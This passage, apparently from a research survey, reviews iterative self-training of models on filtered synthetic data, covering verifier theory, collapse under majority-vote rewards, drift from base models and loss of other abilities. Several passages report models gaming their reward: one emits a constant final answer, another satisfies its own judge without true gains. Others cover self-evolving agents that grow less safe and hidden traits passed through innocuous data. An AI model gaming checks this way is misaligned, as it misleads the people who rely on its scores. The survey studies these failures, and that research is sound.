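Yi and colleagues divide the error after a single round into the noise from a finite synthetic sample, what remains of the original estimate's error, and the verifier's bias. Filtering reduces the effect of the original error but adds the verifier's bias, so a round helps if the verifier is accurate enough and the synthetic sample is large enough. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited samples can't remove all the error in one round, because the accepted data are still skewed toward the old estimate.

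A test of these predictions used an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. A second network, the verifier, was trained to tell real digits from generated ones and selected the most realistic 10% of generated images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the generator got severely worse. The strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 images, so the filter supplied much of the information missing from the generator's small dataset. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

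Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores again rose early and then leveled off, while the unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting score. The regression theorem doesn't strictly apply to such a model because it assumes one correct set of coefficients, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model to recover.

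### When a correct verifier is too loose or too strict

The setting of a filter matters even if its judgments are always right. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also study linear regression, but their verifier knows the truth and accepts every answer within a distance δ of it. Let σ be the amount of random variation that the model adds to its answers, which they compare to sampling temperature. If δ is small enough relative to σ, the initial error is no larger than σ, and enough samples pass, then after T rounds

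expected squared error ≤ (2/9 · (δ/σ)⁴)^T · initial squared error + sampling error.

The initial error's contribution therefore shrinks geometrically, by a factor of at least 72 per round if δ = σ/2 is small enough for the theorem to apply. The sampling error doesn't build up over the rounds.

The fourth power comes from averaging the accepted answers in the single-number example. When the accepted range is narrow compared with the spread of answers, the accepted answers cover it almost evenly. Their average is then close to the middle of the range, and about δ²/(3σ²) of the original error remains. Squaring this fraction gives (δ/σ)⁴/9, and the theorem's bound is twice that.

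If the threshold δ is loose compared with the variation σ in the answers, almost every answer passes, so each model is nearly a copy of the last and progress can be very slow. Sheen and Zhou prove that the number of rounds needed to cut the initial error by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)². By the same logic, sampling at a low temperature could prevent a good filter from correcting a model, because the model rarely produces an answer different enough to be an improvement.

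Too strict a threshold can also hurt. Suppose developers update only some of the model's coefficients and freeze the rest, as many cheaper fine-tuning methods do. The frozen coefficients keep their original errors, which add noise to the fit. A stricter threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them to average out this noise. When the model's answers vary by more than its initial error, total error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. The two sources of sampling noise balance when δ is roughly

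√(number of frozen coefficients / number of original data points).

In one of their simulations, with ten frozen coefficients and 2,000 data points, this is about 0.07. Updating every coefficient removes this trade-off, as long as enough samples still pass the filter.

Strict filtering can also leave training data with little information about the model's errors. If the answers vary little compared with the model's initial error, those that pass the filter come mostly from questions it already answered accurately. Answer checks in self-training have a similar bias toward problems the model can already solve.

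In a test on real data, the researchers trained a simple model to predict people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. Both the fully and the partly updated versions did best at an intermediate threshold. The theory predicts this only for the partly updated version, but the human ratings were noisy, which may have made the strictest thresholds less reliable.

### How good does a verifier have to be?

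*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for classification. As Sheen and Zhou describe the result, the effect of filtering depends on how often the verifier accepts correct labels and how often it accepts incorrect ones. Suppose 30% of the generated labels are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. The odds of a correct label rise fourfold, from 3:7 to 12:7, so 63% of the accepted labels are correct. A verifier that accepted both kinds equally often would reduce the amount of data without raising the share of correct labels.

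Yi and colleagues note that their regression results change smoothly with the verifier's bias, whereas the analysis by Feng and colleagues shows a sharp transition between complete failure and perfect accuracy. A sharp transition makes sense with random errors and only two labels. With enough data, a simple classifier can average out the errors if most accepted labels are correct, but it learns the wrong rule if most are incorrect.

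Assuming that a verifier's errors are random favors self-training. If a verifier accepts a fifth of wrong answers at random, each further round of exact training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. If it instead always accepts one particular wrong answer, filtering never makes that answer rarer relative to correct ones. A language model's mistakes tend to be systematic, so a verifier's average accuracy may be a poor guide to which answers survive ten rounds.

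### Weak data from outside

A filter can only choose among outputs that the model produces. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) shows how little outside help is needed to overcome this limit. In each round, the current model answers every prompt k times, and a perfect check keeps a correct answer if there is one. If all k answers are wrong, the prompt goes to an outside source, such as a human annotator, that answers at least a share b of these prompts correctly. Nobody checks the outside answers. The next model trains on everything gathered so far, with a fixed total weight α for each round's outside answers.

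To have the final model answer correctly with probability at least 1 − ε on a randomly chosen training prompt, it is enough to run

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/b + 2α/(bε) + 1 rounds,

with k ≥ (2 ln T + ln(number of prompts))/b samples per prompt. The guarantee itself fails with a probability of at most 1/T. If the outside source is right only 10% of the time and the target is 99% accuracy on 7,000 prompts, then 74 rounds with 175 samples per prompt are enough when α = 0.01.

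The method works because the outside source solves at least a share b of the remaining prompts in every round. Once a correct answer enters the training data, the next model sometimes reproduces it, and because it passes the check, it gains weight in later rounds. Wrong answers from the outside source aren't reinforced this way. The starting model doesn't matter here, since the outside source supplies the possible answers and the check filters them. The proof doesn't assume a pretrained model.

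This is an extreme case of the filter and outside data replacing the base model, and it relies on strong assumptions. The learner must fit the answers to every training prompt exactly, however little weight they have. The outside source must keep its success rate even on the hardest remaining prompts. The theorem does not cover prompts outside the training set, where most of a model's pretrained behavior would show.

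Amin and colleagues tested a simplified version on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with five rounds of training on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives accuracy on test problems and pass@k on training problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples was correct.

| Training | GSM8K test | GSM8K training, pass@8 | MBPP test | MBPP training, pass@32 |
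|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.9% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 69.8% |
| Five rounds, no filter | 15.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Five rounds, filter only | 37.1% | 72.8% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Five rounds, filter and weak data | 44.6% | 84.3% | 32.8% | 84.0% |

On the programming problems, filtering alone raised single-sample accuracy in training from 22.7% to 62.6%, but pass@32 stayed almost the same, so the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. Adding weak data widened that range but barely changed the test score. The 374 training problems may be too few for the gains to generalize.

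The "outside" source in these experiments was the base model, with its samples concentrated on problems the current model had failed. When the base model produced correct responses, the researchers also used the answer check to select them. The weak-data version therefore drew roughly twice as many samples per round as the filter-only version, which may explain part of its advantage. Concentrating on failed problems helped somewhat, since the GSM8K test score was 42.0% when the extra samples went to randomly chosen problems instead.

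### Several rewards

The way developers combine filters can also override the base model's proportions. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) extends the K-choice model to two rewards. For each pick, the first reward applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If each reward strongly favors a different group of outputs, the loop ends with a share of about q in the group the first reward favors and about 1 − q in the other.

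Suppose the base model produces outputs in the first group 9% of the time and in the second 1%. A single filter that accepts both groups equally would keep the ratio at 9:1, for a drift of 2.30 nats. Alternating between the two rewards with q = 0.5 would produce an even split, for a drift of 2.81 nats. But if each reward is constant within a group, the outputs in that group would keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

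The split is less exact when each reward also gives some weight to outputs in the group it doesn't favor. If each of those outputs gets at most a tenth of the selection weight of an output in the favored group, then by the theorem the first group's final share is between 44% and 56% for q = 0.5.

Falahati and colleagues' image experiments show that a real model can depart far from this prediction. They repeated the CIFAR-10 setup with rewards for two different classes. At q = 0.3, a 30/70 split between the classes would have an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.61 nats. The measured entropy was 0.036, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. It was 1.10 with q = 0.5 and 1.69 with five equally weighted rewards. The theory assumes exact training and a very large K. In practice, the less frequent reward seems to have been too weak to preserve its class.

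They also ran the loop on a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the selected ones. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting only for helpfulness made the responses less safe, and vice versa. Alternating equally between the two kept both scores competitive.

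Alternating between the two rewards also preserved more variety. About 60% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. The second reward slowed the degradation but didn't stop it, as perplexity on held-out text grew by roughly 6 with both rewards and by 8 to 9 with one.

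## What has been measured over successive rounds?

In experiments that track self-training over successive rounds, accuracy usually rises for one to five rounds and then levels off or falls. The variety of the model's answers has generally shrunk where researchers have measured it. Few have measured how far the model moves from its starting point, and the available figures show that distance growing, in one case very suddenly. The worst failures occur when the model itself supplies the reference answers used to grade it.

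### Accuracy and variety in the early experiments

The best-known measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models far weaker than today's. In 2023, Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on PaLM 2-L, the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models. After three rounds, the model scored 41.9% on competition mathematics, only 0.9 points higher than after two rounds and 1.6 points higher than after a single round three times the size. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points. Training on 4,000 problems worked slightly worse than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to variation between training runs.

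Programming test scores fell sooner. Most of the gain on APPS, the programming problems used for training, came in the first round. The second round lowered test scores on both APPS and HumanEval, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as the mathematics set.

The final mathematics model did better than the base model on pass@k at every k tested, usually with the widest gap at k = 1. When each model answered every mathematics problem 64 times and its most common answer was scored, accuracy was 44.0% for the base model and 48.8% for the trained one. These tests compared the base model with a trained model, so they don't show whether pass@k had started to fall between rounds.

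Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found a less favorable pattern in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on everyday-knowledge questions, mathematics and short programs. The first round used human-written solutions. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and training continued from its weights. One version fine-tuned the model on the correct answers. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one, and a third alternated between the two.

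Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then leveled off or dipped. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, repeated fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.9%, but LLaMA-3-8B's only from 66.4% to 69.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from whichever round had the best test score.

Wu and colleagues measured the variety of Mistral-7B's answers by the share of distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning, and the share of distinct equations. By all three measures, the answers became more alike over the rounds, whether they were correct or incorrect and under every version of the training loop.

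In another experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning, and also when fine-tuning alternated with DPO. It rose with DPO alone, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened, so the gains were mostly on easy ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested what the later rounds teach. They collected the problems that a later model solved but the first-round model had failed, then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the loop mostly teaches a model to pick answers it could already produce, as the theory of filtering predicts. The evidence is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among five options has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries.

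### Why the two studies disagree

Pass@k can rise even as correct solutions become less varied. In the earlier example, the base model uses the standard route 8% of the time and the odd one 2%, so with eight samples it has a 57% chance of at least one right answer. If training raises the standard route to 40% and eliminates the odd one, that chance rises to 98%, even though the correct solutions no longer vary. If one problem in ten can be solved only by the odd route, the trained model can no longer solve that problem, but average pass@8 across all ten still rises from 53% to 88%.

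The two studies also tested transfer in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues trained on hard competition problems and saw gains on grade-school ones, while Wu and colleagues trained on grade-school problems and saw losses on harder ones. A model that had narrowed to a few reliable methods could easily improve on easier problems and get worse on harder ones. The training loops differed too, since Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model and kept at most ten solutions per problem.

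Model size may also matter. When Wu and colleagues ran the alternating version on LLaMA-2-70B, variety fell again, but accuracy on MATH rose over the rounds. They suggest that larger models transfer better. But this run also trained only a small set of added weights, which could have limited the damage.

### Successive versions of released models

Developers of released models have run similar loops on much broader tasks, though they publish fewer numbers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, covers five successive versions. For the first four, the newest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on those answers. Up to the third version, training used only samples from the previous version.

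The third version was better overall but had lost some abilities. For example, it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem. The evidence is weak because Meta noticed the loss by reading outputs and gives no figures for the loss or the fix.

Still, the case suggests how a model can lose an ability. According to *Llama 2*, each new version started from the base model. If so, the third version can't have inherited the weakness in rhyming through its weights, and the likely cause is the text it trained on. This could happen without anyone rejecting rhyming, if good rhymes became rare among the highest-scoring samples.

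The report contains another sign of narrowing. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, so finding the best answers required more random sampling than the model's own distribution provides. The developers recommend readjusting the temperature as training proceeds.

For its next generation of models, Meta was more flexible about which model it sampled from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round but sometimes from the model that was best at a particular skill. Meta could therefore still collect training examples of a skill that had weakened in the newest general model.

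More recently, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of rejection sampling in the training of ByteDance's image-and-text model. In each round, the latest model answered new, difficult prompts, and its correct answers joined the fine-tuning data for the next version. ByteDance reports consistent improvements but gives no figures by round. It also used hand-written rules to remove endless repetition, overthinking and other oddities, some of which had evidently passed the check on correctness.

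### When the model supplies the answer key

Since 2025, many experiments have checked outputs against the model's own most common answer instead of an outside source. In the simplest version, the model answers a problem many times, and any output that matches the most common answer passes.

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, had copies of a model debate each problem and vote on the answer. When they trained a single model on outputs that agreed with the vote, its accuracy on competition mathematics peaked after one round and then fell. They then trained several copies, each on its own outputs, with some writing answers and others criticizing them. This system kept improving for five rounds, from 58.8% to 66.0% with Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. Because each copy saw different data, the group kept more variety than one model would. However, every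 answer requires several models.

A majority-vote loop can break down over a longer run. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and a single training step rewarded the outputs that matched the majority answer. On two of three training sets, the model's peak performance on separate competition problems about matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

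The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, to roughly double the base model's. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once, and then collapsed. By the end, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns full reward because the outputs always agree.

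The collapse depended on how many problems the model had to learn. When Shafayat and colleagues ran the same loop on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the model also came to give the same answer every time it attempted a problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy held. The model can settle on an answer to each of 30 problems and then has nothing left to learn, but when there are thousands of new problems, a single habit that works on all of them is easier to learn than thousands of separate answers. That single habit is an extreme case of the shared habits that let small flaws in a filter compound.

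Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse. The base model voted on every problem once, and training used the stored results as labels throughout and reached similar accuracy. Many of these labels are wrong, but the model can't change them by repeating a wrong answer more often. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop.

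### Three methods over three rounds

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared different sources of reward over three rounds in *SeRL*. In their method, SeRL, the model starts from 500 human-written mathematics problems, writes new ones and rewards answers that match the majority. It discards problems on which its answers agree too much or too little. In self-rewarding DPO, the model also writes new problems but grades its answers against a written rubric. Iterative RPO uses human-written problems with known answers and trains the model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

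The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 47.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.2%. Both had already been instruction-tuned.

| Method | Source of reward | Llama, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Qwen, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeRL | Majority vote | 48.6%, 50.4%, 52.6% | 74.2%, 74.8%, 75.8% |
| Iterative RPO | Known answers | 44.0%, 42.9%, 42.5% | 71.4%, 74.0%, 72.8% |
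| Self-rewarding DPO | Model's own grades | 42.4%, 38.3%, 32.7% | 72.6%, 73.8%, 71.6% |

The differences for Qwen are mostly too small to interpret, since a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Llama's 15-point fall under its own grading is far too large to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues compared both kinds of reward with the true answers and found that majority votes were much more accurate than the smaller model's grades.

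Llama's decline under Iterative RPO is more surprising because the filter was correct. Fang and colleagues suspect that one term in the training objective makes the model overfit the chosen solutions. A correct filter controls only what enters the training data, so it doesn't prevent harm from the training step itself.

SeRL depended on discarding problems that were too hard or too easy. Without that rule, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 began to fall sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6%. The model's working was often right, but it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. A model that is unsure of a hard problem can raise its reward by giving the same answer, such as 0, on every attempt, whether or not that answer is correct.

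Even with the rule in place, the gains from majority-vote training may be limited. This training can teach a model to give on its first try the answer it would otherwise reach by voting. Further gains require more accurate votes, and the accuracy of a 16-sample vote did not keep rising over the rounds.

### Distance from the starting model

Few studies have directly measured how far a model drifts over several rounds, and accuracy can't show this. Subramaniam and colleagues found that KL divergence from the base model increased from round to round. They used a separate small model, Gemma-2 2B, to estimate how likely the outputs were, so their figures only roughly approximate the divergence between the trained model and its base.

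In the majority-vote experiment on DAPO, the average divergence per token from the base model jumped at the same point where the reward jumped and test accuracy began to fall. The training objective included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too weak to prevent this. Developers could watch for such a jump without knowing the correct answers, although in this case it did not come before the collapse.

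*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between consecutive rounds of a loop in which one model learns both to produce examples and to judge them. These distances can't simply be added to give total drift. A version trained only to judge also changed noticeably in what it generated, because the two abilities share the same weights.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tracks one kind of drift over four rounds of self-training by measuring entropy, or how uncertain the model is as it writes. The standard loop trained twice on each batch and sampled with top-p 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the standard loop, entropy on the model's own training answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. With exact sampling and a single pass over the data, it stayed flat, at 0.292 nats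 before the first round and 0.296 after the fourth.

This agrees with the theory of unfiltered training. The sharpening came from ordinary sampling settings, and it compounded because cutting off improbable tokens has a stronger effect on a model that is already sharper. Even with exact sampling and one pass, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions shifted slightly, so the entropy result doesn't mean that the whole model was unchanged.

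In the early experiments, Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75 with the same top-p setting, considered only the 50 most probable tokens, and made three passes over each batch in the fine-tuning rounds. The finding above suggests that some of the variety their models lost may have come from these choices rather than from the filter, though they didn't test this.

### Drift in the tasks

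A loop can drift even if nobody retrains the model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write tasks for AI agents that work at a computer's command line. They began with 639 existing tasks. In each of 15 rounds, the model extended the solutions to earlier tasks, then rewrote the instructions and tests to match. A filter ran each solution in a fresh environment and kept the task if the solution passed the tests and the instructions matched them. Some of these tasks became starting points for the next round. The process produced 37,484 tasks in total.

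The wording moved away from that of existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero when two texts use words in the same proportions and never exceeds 1. The divergence from Terminal-Bench 2, a standard test of command-line agents, was 0.358 in round one, 0.387 in round five, 0.426 in round ten and 0.433 in round 15. Most of the increase came by round ten, so the drift appears to have slowed. The divergence from two other benchmarks also rose.

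The tasks also became much harder. The median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. The share of new tasks that passed the check on solutions barely changed, from 77.5% in round one to 78.0% in round 15, and the mix of subjects stayed about the same. Developers who tracked only the pass rate and the subject mix would have missed the changes in wording and difficulty.

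Of the 363 starting tasks with descendants in the first round, only 218 still had any in the last. The typical task also became more similar to its nearest neighbor in the same round, as their similarity score rose from 0.22 to 0.46, where 1 means identical. Li and colleagues limited how many tasks could descend from one parent, and no starting task accounted for more than 0.77% of any round.

The tasks remained useful for training as their text grew less similar to the benchmarks. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on its own successful attempts at tasks from one, two and three rounds, its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 41.2% to 42.3%, 44.6% and 47.9% respectively. They interpreted the growing distance from the benchmarks as evidence that the tasks were new rather than copied. This distance doesn't measure drift from the pretrained model, because it is the distance to three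 sets of test tasks, not to the model's original output.

### Behavior the filter never checks

Most multi-round experiments test skills outside the training task only by accuracy on other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, Llama's score rose from 34.0% to 35.1% after three rounds of SeRL, and Qwen's rose from 57.3% to 57.4%. This suggests that the mathematics training left general knowledge intact. The scores are little evidence of whether the models would still refuse harmful requests or how they would behave in an unfamiliar conversation.

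In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents that learn from their own experience became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that some introduced security flaws into tools they made and reused. The problem affected agents built on leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results show that a loop aimed at better performance can erode other behavior. But an agent's memory and tools can change while the model's weights stay the same, so the results don't show how quickly this happens when developers train a model on its own filtered outputs.

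Training text can also carry traits that no reasonable filter would screen for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In one case, they prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model sometimes answered questions about its favorite animal with lines such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, and another group found it in Gemma 3 4B.

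A correctness check on the numbers would not have removed the trait. Something similar could happen in self-training, where each model learns from text written by a closely related model, and a quirk might then survive repeated filtering. But this experiment had only one round of training, and the trait came from a deliberate prompt. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. If that is right, loops that train all the weights may be much less prone to it.

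### Missing tests

Many of these results come from a single run of a loop, as is normal in the field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies, found in an October 2026 search, whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Some of these systems train a model, while others rewrite prompts, tools or software. The table shows how many studies reported each kind of evidence.

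| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes, settings or the final version | 60% |
| Separate tests across rounds or checkpoints | 43% |
| Comparison with another method on the same budget | 37% |
| Separate tests of at least two complete runs of the loop | 22% |
| Control run with useless or random feedback | 19% |
| Scores from both the loop's own filter and a separate test, for the same rounds | 11% |

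The first figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and when people rechecked a random sample, the share fell to 45%.

Control runs matter because selection alone can look like progress. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if a loop tries 99 changes, none of which affects true performance, and keeps any that beats the current best score. If the scores contain independent random errors, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard errors, or five points if the standard error is two points.

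Separate tests in every round would catch this, and would also show when a model has learned to satisfy the filter without improving. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge approved 72% of its outputs at first and 94% later, but the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. In another, a system for reading heart traces cut its error rate on its training data by almost half over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, and its results on three of them got worse in the last round.

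Repeating a full loop is expensive, which helps explain why few researchers do it. Singh and colleagues say that even repeating their test of different dataset sizes would have cost too much. Chen and colleagues stress that a missing test doesn't mean a loop failed, and most of the loops they examined may well have improved their systems.

One checklist for evaluating studies covers performance, repeatability and grading quality, but not how far a system has moved from its starting point. A study could therefore meet every requirement without measuring drift.

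## Does distance from the base model predict what is lost?

When researchers train one model on one task in several ways, the versions that move furthest from the base model usually lose the most of their other abilities. Distance predicts loss much less reliably across different tasks, and a model that diverges little overall can still change a lot in its rare behavior. Training a model on its own accepted answers often does less damage than training it on another model's answers, provided the samples come from a recent version of the model.

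Most experiments on this question start from an instruction-tuned model, so their distances and losses are relative to that model, not the pretrained one.

### The evidence for KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the fine-tuning examples came from stronger language models. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

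Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of other abilities. Fine-tuning reached similar scores only by degrading older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs to find out what determined the loss, so they built a toy version. They trained a small network to classify 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even answer counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd answer for an odd digit. Reinforcement learning could lead to any mixture of correct answers, while fine-tuning trained the network toward an arbitrary one, such as always answering 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones.

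KL(start‖trained) on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in accuracy lost on clothing (R² = 0.96), and results from all the training methods fell on one curve. KL divergence in the other order had an R² of 0.93, and no measure of weight change exceeded 0.58. Fine-tuning on the correct labels nearest to the starting network's own answers reduced accuracy on clothing less than reinforcement learning did, so in this setting the algorithm mattered less than the distribution it taught.

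R² was 0.96 for the toy network but 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value partly to noisy estimates. They don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Why a filter should find a nearby model

As described earlier, an exact pass/fail filter produces the model closest to the starting model among those that always pass. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also ends at the closest always-passing model that the network can represent. Their proof treats each update as filtering the current model's samples and then fitting the model to those that passed. It assumes a mathematically convenient family of models that generally doesn't include neural networks.

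There is also a mismatch between the proof and the experiments. The proof minimizes KL(trained‖start), but the best predictor of loss was KL(start‖trained), which is infinite for a model that never fails. A formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) helps to close the gap. If the starting model passes with probability a and the trained model with probability r, then

If the starting model's outputs pass with probability a and the trained model's pass with probability r, the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is KL(trained‖start) = r · ln(r/a) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − a)) + r · (KL among passing outputs) + (1 − r) · (KL among failing outputs). The first two terms measure the change in pass rate, and the last two measure changes in the distribution within passing and failing outputs.

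The first two terms are the least movement that can produce the new pass rate, and any further movement comes from something other than the change in accuracy. The other two terms are zero if training preserves the proportions within each group. Reversing the order of the two models changes the numbers, but for any pass rate below 100%, the nearest model is still the one that keeps the old proportions. For the sum 47 + 38, going from 25% to 90% correct requires at least 0.95 nats in one order and 1.19 in the other.

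Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other, caused little loss. So did a simpler method that trained only on the correct answers the model had just sampled, which is filtered self-training with a new round at every training step. Ordinary fine-tuning caused much more loss, as did a method that learned from fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than training on incorrect answers.

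### How old can the samples be?

Practical loops take many training steps on each batch, so the samples go out of date as the model changes. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

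One version was trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, another on its own correct answers, sampled once before training, and a third with GRPO. The table gives results for the two smallest models. In each cell, the first number is the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, and the second is KL(start‖trained) on the trained task.

| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
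|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own answers sampled once | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, larger model's answers | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own answers sampled once | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, larger model's answers | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

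The models that trained on their own answers, sampled once, often lost about as much as the models that trained on another model's text. This case is important here because it is a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues then had two Qwen models sample new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data). These models matched or beat models fine-tuned on the larger model's answers in instruction following and general knowledge, and they lost little or no accuracy on other tasks. Sampling new answers once per epoch was enough to remove most of the damage.

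The filter can't have caused the damage from a single batch, because its ideal target is the model closest to the base model whose outputs pass. Even raising the pass rate from 50% to 99% requires a KL divergence of only 1.61 nats, with the arguments in the order Chen and colleagues used. Llama's divergence on general knowledge was 39.3. If that figure is an average per output, as the definition of KL suggests, nearly all of the movement came from how the model was fitted to the samples.

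Stale data is a likely cause, much as Thinking Machines suggested for its unfiltered experiment. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary fine-tuning data, which often contain tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Ignoring those tokens during training nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities. A model's own samples contain few such tokens at first, but old samples could begin to conflict with the model as it changes.

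The encouraging result may not apply to STaR or ReST-EM. Both generate new samples each round but restart from the base model, so from the second round on, the base model is trained on a different model's text. Continuing from the latest weights keeps the data closer to the model being trained, but it also carries over any damage. Still, one round may do less harm than it did to these small models. Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on much larger models and found no major losses on the 23 reasoning tasks they checked.

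### Why the correlations differ

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss across the 18 results in the table. A straight line therefore explains about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models.

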